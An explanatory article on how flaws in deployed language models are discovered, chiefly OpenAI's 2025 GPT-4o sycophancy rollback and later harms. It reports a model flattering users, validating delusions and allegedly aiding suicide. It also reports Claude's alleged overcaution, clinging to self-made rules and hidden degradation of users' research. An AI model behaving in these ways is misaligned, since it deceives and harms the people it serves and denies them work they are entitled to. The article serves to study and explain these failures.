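# How long it takes to discover behavioral flaws in widely deployed language models

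## How model updates reach users, and what counts as discovering a flaw

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models, as do many tools for programming, customer service and office work that other companies sell under their own names. Developers change the models often, and a change that improves a model in one respect can make it worse in another. They may not find out until users complain.

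A behavioral flaw is a recurring way in which a model acts against its developer's stated intent or its users' interests. Server outages and slow replies do not count. Some flaws are common enough to have names. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025 because of sycophancy. A hallucination is a fluent, confident statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used to train or test a model without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

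### How developers build and change a chat model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting the text in an enormous collection. The resulting base model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with another question.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of this process for the models in ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-rated responses more likely and low-rated ones less likely. The ratings combine several reward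 signals, including whether the response is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it.

How the signals are weighted affects the outcome as much as which signals are chosen. In the simplest scheme, the total reward for a response *y* is a weighted sum, R(*y*) = w₁r₁(*y*) + w₂r₂(*y*). Suppose r₁ measures accuracy and r₂ measures how much users like the reply. A blunt, correct reply scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.4 on user liking, while a flattering, less accurate one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the blunt reply gets the higher reward, 0.80 to 0.66. With weights of 0.5 each, the flattering reply does, 0.75 to 0.65, and training then makes flattery more likely even though nobody at the company asked for it.

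OpenAI repeats post-training for every major update. GPT-4o received five such updates in its first year in ChatGPT, all under the same name, and each combined many small adjustments that engineers had first tested separately. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and safety checks on the candidate, and expert staff talk with it. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small random share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

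### Changes outside the weights

In the broad sense that matters to users, a model update is any change that alters what they receive. The change can be to the model's weights, the system prompt, the default settings, or the serving software. The system prompt is a set of standing behavioral instructions for the model that the developer places before every conversation. Default settings control things like how long the model reasons before answering. Serving software carries requests to the machines that run the model and carries the answers back.

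A change to the system prompt can alter a chatbot's behavior, as happened with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to xAI's account, as reported by The Decoder (2025), someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt in the early hours of 14 May 2025, and Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and the behavior stopped after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

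Less conspicuous edits can cause problems that are harder to notice. In April 2026 Anthropic capped the length of the model's messages in Claude Code, its programming tool, by adding a line to the system prompt. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later found that the line lowered performance by 3% on one of them, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company removed the line four days after release.

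A new model can have different default settings from the one it replaces. GPT-5 reasoned at a medium level unless a developer chose otherwise. Its successor, GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, defaulted to no reasoning so that it could reply faster. OpenAI announced the change in its *Changelog*, but a developer who missed the notice and changed only the model's name in an application would have turned reasoning off unintentionally.

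Serving software is the layer outsiders can see least. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists some of its parts: the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content, and the sampling logic that picks each next word from the model's probabilities. The company warns that updates to these parts occasionally cause minor differences in behavior while the weights stay the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a more serious case, in which three separate faults of this sort degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. The complaints at first looked like normal variation. OpenAI had a shorter episode in September 2026, when it fixed a bug in image encoding (the step that converts a picture into input for the model) three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It advised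 developers who relied on images to rerun their evaluations.

A bad answer looks the same from the outside whichever layer caused it. Finding the cause of a recognized flaw, called attribution, is therefore a separate task from noticing the flaw and can take much longer.

### The routes to users

Model updates reach users most directly through the developer's own app. They also reach users through other companies' software, which sends text to the model and receives its replies through an application programming interface (API). Cloud companies resell access too. Anthropic offers its model Claude Opus 5.5 in its own apps, on its developer platform, and through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. OpenAI's models became available through Amazon's Bedrock service in June 2026.

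Some users also reach models through integrators, the companies and developers that build products on a model someone else trained. These users may not know which model they are using, let alone which version. In a forum post titled *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*, a developer on the software-building platform Replit asked whether its GPT-4o connection would keep working after OpenAI retired the model. The answer depended on a choice Replit had made, which the developer could not see.

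A flaw may reach only some of a model's users, depending on how they access it. The Claude Code changes of spring 2026 did not affect Anthropic's API because they were made to the company's own products, not to the model. By contrast, on 28 May 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API without changing the model's name.

### Pinned versions, aliases and rollbacks

Integrators have some control over when an update reaches them. They can request a pinned version, which is a fixed snapshot of the model (such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929), or an alias, which is a name that the developer keeps pointed at the newest snapshot (such as claude-sonnet-4-5). Anthropic explained in its 2025 documentation that it typically moved aliases within a week of a new release. It considered aliases useful for experiments but recommended specific versions over them.

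A model's name doesn't always show whether the version behind it can change. From the 4.6 generation of Claude onward, a name without a date is itself a pinned version, and Anthropic calls the belief that it isn't a common misconception in its documentation. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI changed the model behind that alias on 7 October and again on 24 November 2026, and both times recommended other models for finished products. When OpenAI pointed the name gpt-realtime-mini at a newer snapshot in January 2026, it kept the older one available under its dated name.

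Resellers add their own update rules. Customers of Microsoft's cloud can let a deployment upgrade as soon as a new default version appears, keep the current version until it expires, or refuse automatic upgrades. Pinning a version is temporary, because Microsoft warns that a deployment that refuses upgrades will stop working when its model retires. OpenAI released the image model gpt-image-1.5 in December 2025, and by June 2026 OpenAI's *Deprecations* had announced that the model would be removed on 1 December.

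Pinning a model version protects an integrator from flaws in newer weights, but it also keeps any flaws in the chosen weights. Anthropic does not change the weights behind an existing model name, so it releases corrected weights under a new name, and an integrator benefits only after switching. Pinning does not protect against faults in the serving software, which both old and new versions run on.

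When a flaw is serious, the developer of a hosted model can return users to an earlier version, because the model runs on machines that the developer or its cloud partners control. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours. Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall open weights after release. The developer can publish a corrected version and urge people to adopt it, but every copy of the old one keeps its flaw until its owner replaces it.

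### Six dates for one flaw

Claims about how long it took to discover a flaw often disagree because they use different start and end points. Six dates cover the history of any flaw. The right-hand column applies them to an invented example, a model that tends to leave out the cancellation terms when it summarizes contracts.

| Date | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The change that causes the flaw enters the model or the software around it | 20 January: engineers add a reward signal that favors short summaries |
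| First exposure | The first users receive the flawed version | 1 March: the update goes out |
| First observation | Anyone at all notices the behavior | 4 March: a paralegal posts two examples on a forum |
| Recognition | The developer accepts that the behavior is a flaw | 1 August: an integrator sends the developer an audit of 400 summaries, and the developer confirms the pattern |
| Attribution | The developer finds the cause | 20 August: engineers trace the omissions to the reward signal |
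| Removal | Users no longer receive the flawed behavior | 10 September: a retrained version replaces the old one |

The paralegal posted about this flaw three days after users were first exposed to it, but the developer didn't recognize it as a flaw until day 153. The discovery gap is the longer of these two measures, the time from a flaw's first exposure to users until the developer recognizes it as a flaw. For the first three days, nobody had noticed the flaw. For the other 150, somebody had, but the developer either didn't know or wasn't convinced. Better testing might have shortened the first period, but only better handling of complaints could have shortened the second.

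The dates do not always follow the order in the table. Removal can come before attribution, because a developer can roll back a model before understanding the cause of the flaw. First exposure can also come before the announced release, because A/B tests give some users the model early.

Real records seldom include all six. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's incident log for that summer's faults, dates one bug from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic described the bug there on 9 September, reported on 12 September that it had identified the root causes of the quality problems, and closed the incident on 17 September. It thanked users for detailed reports but did not record when the first one arrived or when its own staff first accepted that something was wrong. A public acknowledgment shows only that the company had recognized the problem by that date.

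Recognition can also be partial. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) describes a dispute in late November 2026, when users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, including machine learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything. He granted that some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude clings to rules it has made for itself during long tasks, and said the company was working to reduce it. Anthropic thus recognized a flaw in some of the behavior users had observed but rejected their explanation. This is enough to date the recognition, which requires agreement that something is wrong but not about why.

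### Unknown, underestimated or accepted

A flaw can persist because the developer is unaware of it, though that is not always the reason. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the company's internal use. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

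In other cases the developer knows of a drawback and judges it minor. Earlier that March, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Its internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence on most tasks but much shorter waits, and it explained its reasoning to users inside the product. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April and called the change "the wrong tradeoff". It had underestimated how much users would mind the loss its tests had detected.

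A developer may also understand a behavior fully and release it anyway. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model had safeguards that deliberately weakened its work on certain tasks, including some AI research, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, writing that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". AI researchers reacted angrily, as Pearl recounts, and Anthropic apologized, again conceding that it had made the wrong tradeoff. Anthropic intended the behavior, so it counts as a flaw only because it worked against users' interests. The company knew of the behavior from the start, so the discovery gap would be zero unless recognition means accepting that the behavior was a mistake, which Anthropic did only after the protests. In that case, the gap is the time the company took to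 change its mind.

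## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a flaw recognized in three days

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is unusually well documented. The company had published two accounts by 2 May, and The New York Times interviewed employees who had worked on the update later that year. The update changed the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. About five days after the release began, OpenAI had returned all users to an earlier version.

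### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It expected users to find the change subtle and did little to explain it. BGR found one paragraph about the update in the official release notes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Complaints reached Altman on the day of the release. When an X user wrote that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", he agreed and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). By Saturday he had also conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Because the user wrote "lately" on release day, the complaint was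 probably about behavior that predated the release. Altman's post that Sunday also blamed "the last couple of" updates.

Over the weekend, users of Reddit and X posted ChatGPT replies that made the flaw easy to see. When one person asked in deliberately garbled spelling for an estimate of their IQ, ChatGPT put it at 130 to 145. Another proposed a business selling "shit on a stick", and ChatGPT called the idea genius in a reply that *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) reproduces at length. A third said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the answer began "That's incredibly powerful", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025). In one of the more worrying screenshots, which appears in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025), ChatGPT seemed to tell a user it was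 proud of them for coming off their medication.

A screenshot can't show how often a model behaves this way, and several of these users were baiting it. But OpenAI was no milder in its own account of 2 May, where it wrote that the updated model had also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Ordinary users were the first to raise concerns publicly, but a team of testers inside the company had objected before the release.

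OpenAI's staff spent two days watching early usage and feedback. By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model wasn't behaving as they had expected, and Altman announced that the company was working on fixes. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces both versions, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included instructions to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

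OpenAI changed the prompt quickly, but this left the flattering model in place. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out at the time that sycophancy learned in fine-tuning is stored in the model's weights, so instructions cannot simply switch it off. OpenAI began the rollback on Monday 28 April and spread it over a day to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Free users had the earlier version by Tuesday, and Altman expected paying users to have it later that day.

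### The cause OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's explanation changed during the week. After Sunday's patch, Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at the company, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Willison at first blamed the line about matching the user's vibe. He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the line was not the cause, and that other observers had reported it was much older than the update.

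On Tuesday OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed training that had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. According to the 2 May account, the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

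Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.30 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the total reward 0.12 points toward flattery. With any one change, the honest reply still leads by 0.18, so an engineer who tests that change alone sees nothing wrong. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.06, and training favors it. The effects of real changes may not simply add up, and the changes can also interact in ways that no separate test would reveal.

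OpenAI called this diagnosis an "early assessment". It wrote that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Stronger evidence would come from retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measuring how sycophantic each version was. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such an experiment.

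Employees later gave the New York Times a simpler explanation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Teams that had examined the parts of the update concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This fits the 2 May account but singles out one part of the update, again without a published measurement.

It is unclear how new the reward based on thumbs data was. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, understood the company to mean that it had never added one before. Yet the 29 April post describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models. Perhaps only this use of the data was new.

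Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained to predict human preferences often favored a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one. A reward based on what people like can therefore be expected to encourage some flattery. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the April flaw came from the thumbs signal and how much from the rest of the update, and OpenAI may not know either.

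### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI's usual checks on the update included automated tests, which it calls offline evaluations, of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those for behavior. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy, even though sycophancy was against the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

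A suitable test would have been easy to find. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law links to two public datasets for testing it. In response to the 2 May account, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he hoped the company would now have an evaluation for every goal in the Model Spec.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could do harm with the model's help. They also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A model that praises a poor business plan, or agrees too readily with an angry person, could pass them easily. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception but used them more to track overall progress than to block a release. It used red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, only for its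 most advanced models and for risky new products.

The flawed version, which employees came to call HH, did best in the A/B test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many candidate versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them down to the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told the reporters. By then, the return rate had become an important measure of success for the ChatGPT team.

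OpenAI acknowledged afterward that the A/B test lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. The test also measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. Training had favored replies likely to earn a thumbs-up, and the test counted thumbs-ups, along with preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both. To be an independent check, the test also needed to measure something else, such as whether the model's praise was deserved.

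The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested another reason at the time. She compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 version of Coca-Cola that won taste tests but then provoked a public backlash. She wrote that a flattering answer probably wins when a user compares two answers side by side, but that people come to hate flattery when it is everywhere. This is consistent with OpenAI's admission that it had not accounted for how interactions evolve over time.

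It is also possible that the A/B test measured the average user correctly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who hated HH as OpenAI's most vocal users, and vocal users may not be typical. Joanne Jang, then the company's head of model behavior, said some people had enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-rich personality, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). If the test was correct, most users may have liked a model that was bad for some of them, and averaging their ratings would not have revealed the problem.

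Only the remaining check, in which expert staff talked with the model, turned up a sign of the flaw. In these conversations, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", some of the testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's leaders had to weigh these reports against good numbers. They released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

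Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

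Both accounts could be literally true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a finding of the formal tests. They still give different impressions of what the company knew. OpenAI was officially explaining its own mistake, while the employees' account rests partly on anonymous sources. The Slack messages could settle the matter, but they are not public.

### Caught quickly or overruled?

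The discovery gap was three days, measured from the start of the rollout to OpenAI's conclusion on Sunday. Counting from the A/B test would make it longer, since some users received HH earlier, on a date OpenAI has not given. The gap would be only about a day if Altman's informal reply to the complaint about a yes-man counts as recognition by the company. If the Model Behavior team's view counts, part of OpenAI had recognized the flaw before most users saw it.

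OpenAI acted fast, counting from the public release. It softened the behavior within hours of concluding that something was wrong, restored an earlier model within two days, and then published a detailed account of its errors. It could act this fast partly because it had an earlier version ready, although that version was also sycophantic enough that Altman had included it in his complaint.

The flaw was also recognized quickly in large part because the flattery was so crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". When the model called a plan to sell excrement on sticks genius, users could recognize the flattery without a statistical test. If the flattery had been more plausible, users would have had little to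 post, and OpenAI might have taken far longer to notice the flaw with the same monitoring.

Critics focused more on what happened before the release. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that when expert testers sense something wrong, the company must at least find out why before it launches. He thought the testers should be able to block a release until someone persuades them otherwise.

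The testers' warning was harder to judge at the time than it seems in hindsight. "Slightly off" is vague, and testers may well have felt the same about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI has not published how often its testers' doubts prove right, so outsiders cannot judge how many harmless updates a tester veto would have delayed.

That defense is more convincing under OpenAI's version of events than under the employees'. A vague unease is hard to act on, but a company can test for sycophancy if it suspects it, and the tests existed. OpenAI could have held the update back and measured the behavior that worried its testers, rather than choosing between their judgment and its metrics.

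The episode is therefore better described as an overruled warning than as a quickly caught flaw. The rapid rollback limited the harm, but the company already had people who could detect the problem and gave their judgment too little weight. Georgetown Law's brief leaves open the question of who authorized the release. It also notes that OpenAI had reduced its safety staff and, according to the Financial Times, the time it spent on safety testing. The brief does not show that these cuts led to the mistake, and spending more time on the existing safety tests would not have added the missing test for sycophancy.

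### The promised changes

OpenAI promised to make sycophancy evaluations part of its launch process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight in launch decisions and offer some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its 29 April post had also promised users a choice of default personalities.

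At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law found that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had done any of this, because the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification. A week later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores on prepared conversations of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model, where lower is better. Early A/B tests of GPT-5 also measured sycophancy, which the April test had not. Sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users than with GPT-4o, and 75% less common among paying users.

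OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, which addresses the problem more directly than a system prompt can. But if the scoring method misses some forms of sycophancy, a model trained on it may learn those forms and still do well on any test that uses the same method. The A/B figures are somewhat more reassuring because they come from real conversations, though they too are OpenAI's own and the company called them preliminary.

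In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced evaluations for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations with people who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran them retrospectively on the 15 August version of GPT-5, then its default model, which gave acceptable responses only 51% of the time on emotional reliance and 27% on mental health. The 3 October version scored 98% and 93%. The low August scores show that a model released after the promised reforms had serious weaknesses that its launch tests could not measure. They don't describe ordinary use, because OpenAI built the new tests around cases its models handled badly.

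The promise to block launches is the hardest to check, because outsiders see only the models that OpenAI releases. The closest thing to a public test was the release of GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the Instant model did slightly worse than its October predecessor on emotional reliance, both on prepared conversations and in early A/B tests, although the A/B result was statistically weak. The model still did better than the August version. OpenAI released it and said it would keep investigating. The company has never said how large a decline would stop a launch, so the release didn't break the promise, but it is also little evidence that the promise constrains what OpenAI releases.

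Evidence on the other promises is mixed. Users can now choose among personalities such as "candid" and "quirky". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on the model before its release in April 2026. This resembles the alpha phase, but OpenAI had described a test that interested users could opt into, not one for selected partners. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, it announced the change in a separate post, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which is far more than the April 2025 update received.

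OpenAI now reports less publicly on sycophancy. The GPT-5.1 addendum gives no separate score for it, and neither does the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which does report results for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI may still internally run the test it adopted because of the April failure, but readers can no longer see the default model's results.

OpenAI also remained interested in usage metrics like those on which HH had done well. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

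## Sycophancy that outlasted the rollback

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored at the end of April 2025 flattered users less than the one it replaced, but Altman's complaint about yes-man behavior had applied to both versions. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT, with one short interruption, until February 2026. In that time journalists, families and eventually OpenAI described users who had become deluded, dependent or suicidal during long conversations with the chatbot. How far the model caused this is still disputed.

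### Early tests of sycophancy

Researchers had studied sycophancy for years. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested language models for it in 2022. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues published a broader study, and Wei and colleagues proposed a way to train it out.

Most of this early work measured agreement with explicit claims, such as whether a model would accept that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader behavior, "social sycophancy", in which a model approves of the user's actions, outlook or self-image. Such a reply can even contradict the user, as when someone writes that they think they did something wrong and the model answers that they did what was right for them. A test built on factual questions can't catch this, because there is no correct answer to compare the reply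 with.

### From news reports to lawsuits

One early report was Kashmir Hill's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling*, which the New York Times published on 13 June 2025, 46 days after the rollback began. Researchers now use the term "delusional spiraling" for cases in which long exchanges with a chatbot leave someone highly confident of an outlandish belief. In one well-known case, an accountant had started out using a chatbot for everyday office tasks. The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, has documented almost 300, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). That total is a poor guide to how common the problem is, since it includes only cases that came to the project's attention.

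Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who died by suicide on 11 April. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. Adam had started talking to ChatGPT in September 2024. His parents allege that it gave him instructions for suicide, helped him write a note and advised him not to tell them about an earlier attempt. Fortune (2025) reported that they blame GPT-4o's humanlike manner and tendency toward sycophancy. Adam died 13 days before OpenAI began releasing the April update. If his parents are right, the flaw was already present in versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had not withdrawn.

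OpenAI answered in court on 25 November, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre recounts that OpenAI also argued that his misuse of the product had contributed to any harm, and pointed out that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. Both accounts could be true, since a long chat history could contain a hundred referrals to help as well as the replies his parents describe.

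Seven other parties had sued OpenAI earlier that month, according to PolitiFact. Four of their cases concern suicides. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. This account of the allegations comes from 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese-language record of corporate conduct that draws on an Associated Press story.

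People were still filing new suits in 2026, some long after the events. In July, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, reported on a suit over the suicide of an Alabama woman the year before. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT stoked her religious delusions. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that Florida sued OpenAI in June and eight more states sued on 14 October. The eight states make broader claims, including that OpenAI gave deceptive assurances of safety and improperly collected children's data, but they also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and make them dependent.

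In late August 2025, around the time of the Raine suit, OpenAI wrote that its systems had at times not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and it listed safeguards in long conversations among the things it needed to strengthen. It had acknowledged in April that the model was too flattering, but in August it did not attribute the model's failures with people in distress to sycophancy.

The discovery gap for this more serious flaw can't be measured exactly because OpenAI has not said which version of GPT-4o first behaved this way. The gap was four months counting from the rollback, or almost a year counting from Adam Raine's first conversations.

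### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, gives three estimates of how many active users show signs of trouble in a given week:

- around 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania
- around 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent
- around 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT

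OpenAI did not give the number of weekly users in the same post, but press reports at the time assumed about 800 million. On that basis, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week, and 0.07% is 560,000. One person can show more than one kind of sign, so adding the three estimates would count some people twice.

OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially. Such conversations are so rare that small differences in method have a large effect on the estimates. A detector sensitive enough to find most real cases will also flag some people who are not in crisis, and these false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

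Suppose, as an invented example, that 0.02% of 800 million users are in a psychotic or manic crisis. A detector finds 90% of them, which is 144,000 people, and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, which is about 400,000. In total, it flags 0.07% of all users, more than three times the true share. Missed cases would lower the estimate. OpenAI did not publish the error rates needed to tell which effect is larger.

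The same post has direct evidence about GPT-4o, which was still available to paying users. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared its answers in difficult conversations with those of the new version of GPT-5. They found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers on severe mental health symptoms, 42% fewer on emotional reliance, and 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm. The experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the percentages are less precise than they look, but GPT-4o did worse in all three areas.

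### What the evidence shows about cause

OpenAI's percentages include everyone who shows signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Some of these users would have shown the same signs without a chatbot, and some may have received useful help from ChatGPT. To find out how many crises the model caused, researchers would need to compare ChatGPT users with similar people who used no chatbot or a less sycophantic one.

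*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examines chat logs in which users expressed delusions, many of them about the chatbot being sentient. The users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages, and the chatbots did so in 28.6% of theirs. The researchers then compared a statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influence each other with one that leaves out the chatbot's influence on the user. The two-way model fitted much better, with a likelihood ratio statistic of about 2,988, far more than chance would produce.

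This fits the idea that the chatbots helped reinforce the delusions. But the sample includes only people who had delusions, so it can't show how often chatbots have this effect. A statistical model of this kind also can't fully rule out that some users were getting worse for other reasons.

Experiments can separate cause from coincidence because researchers randomly assign who gets the sycophantic chatbot. Cheng and colleagues ran three, with 2,405 participants in all. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real past conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot endorsed the actions of half the participants but not those of the rest.

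Participants who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, an increase of roughly 25%. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or repair the relationship, a drop of about 10%. When participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

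The study compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the effect of criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem and followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. All three chatbots ran on the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. The researchers asked participants with a chatbot to hold twelve conversations about personal matters over three weeks.

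People who used the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small. The sycophantic chatbot's users also became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. Yet they spent no less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no worse. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, an obviously vulnerable group.

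In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Kraut and Yang (2026) had 625 active ChatGPT users stop using AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness, with a coefficient of −0.10. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so the result concerns AI use in general rather than flattery specifically.

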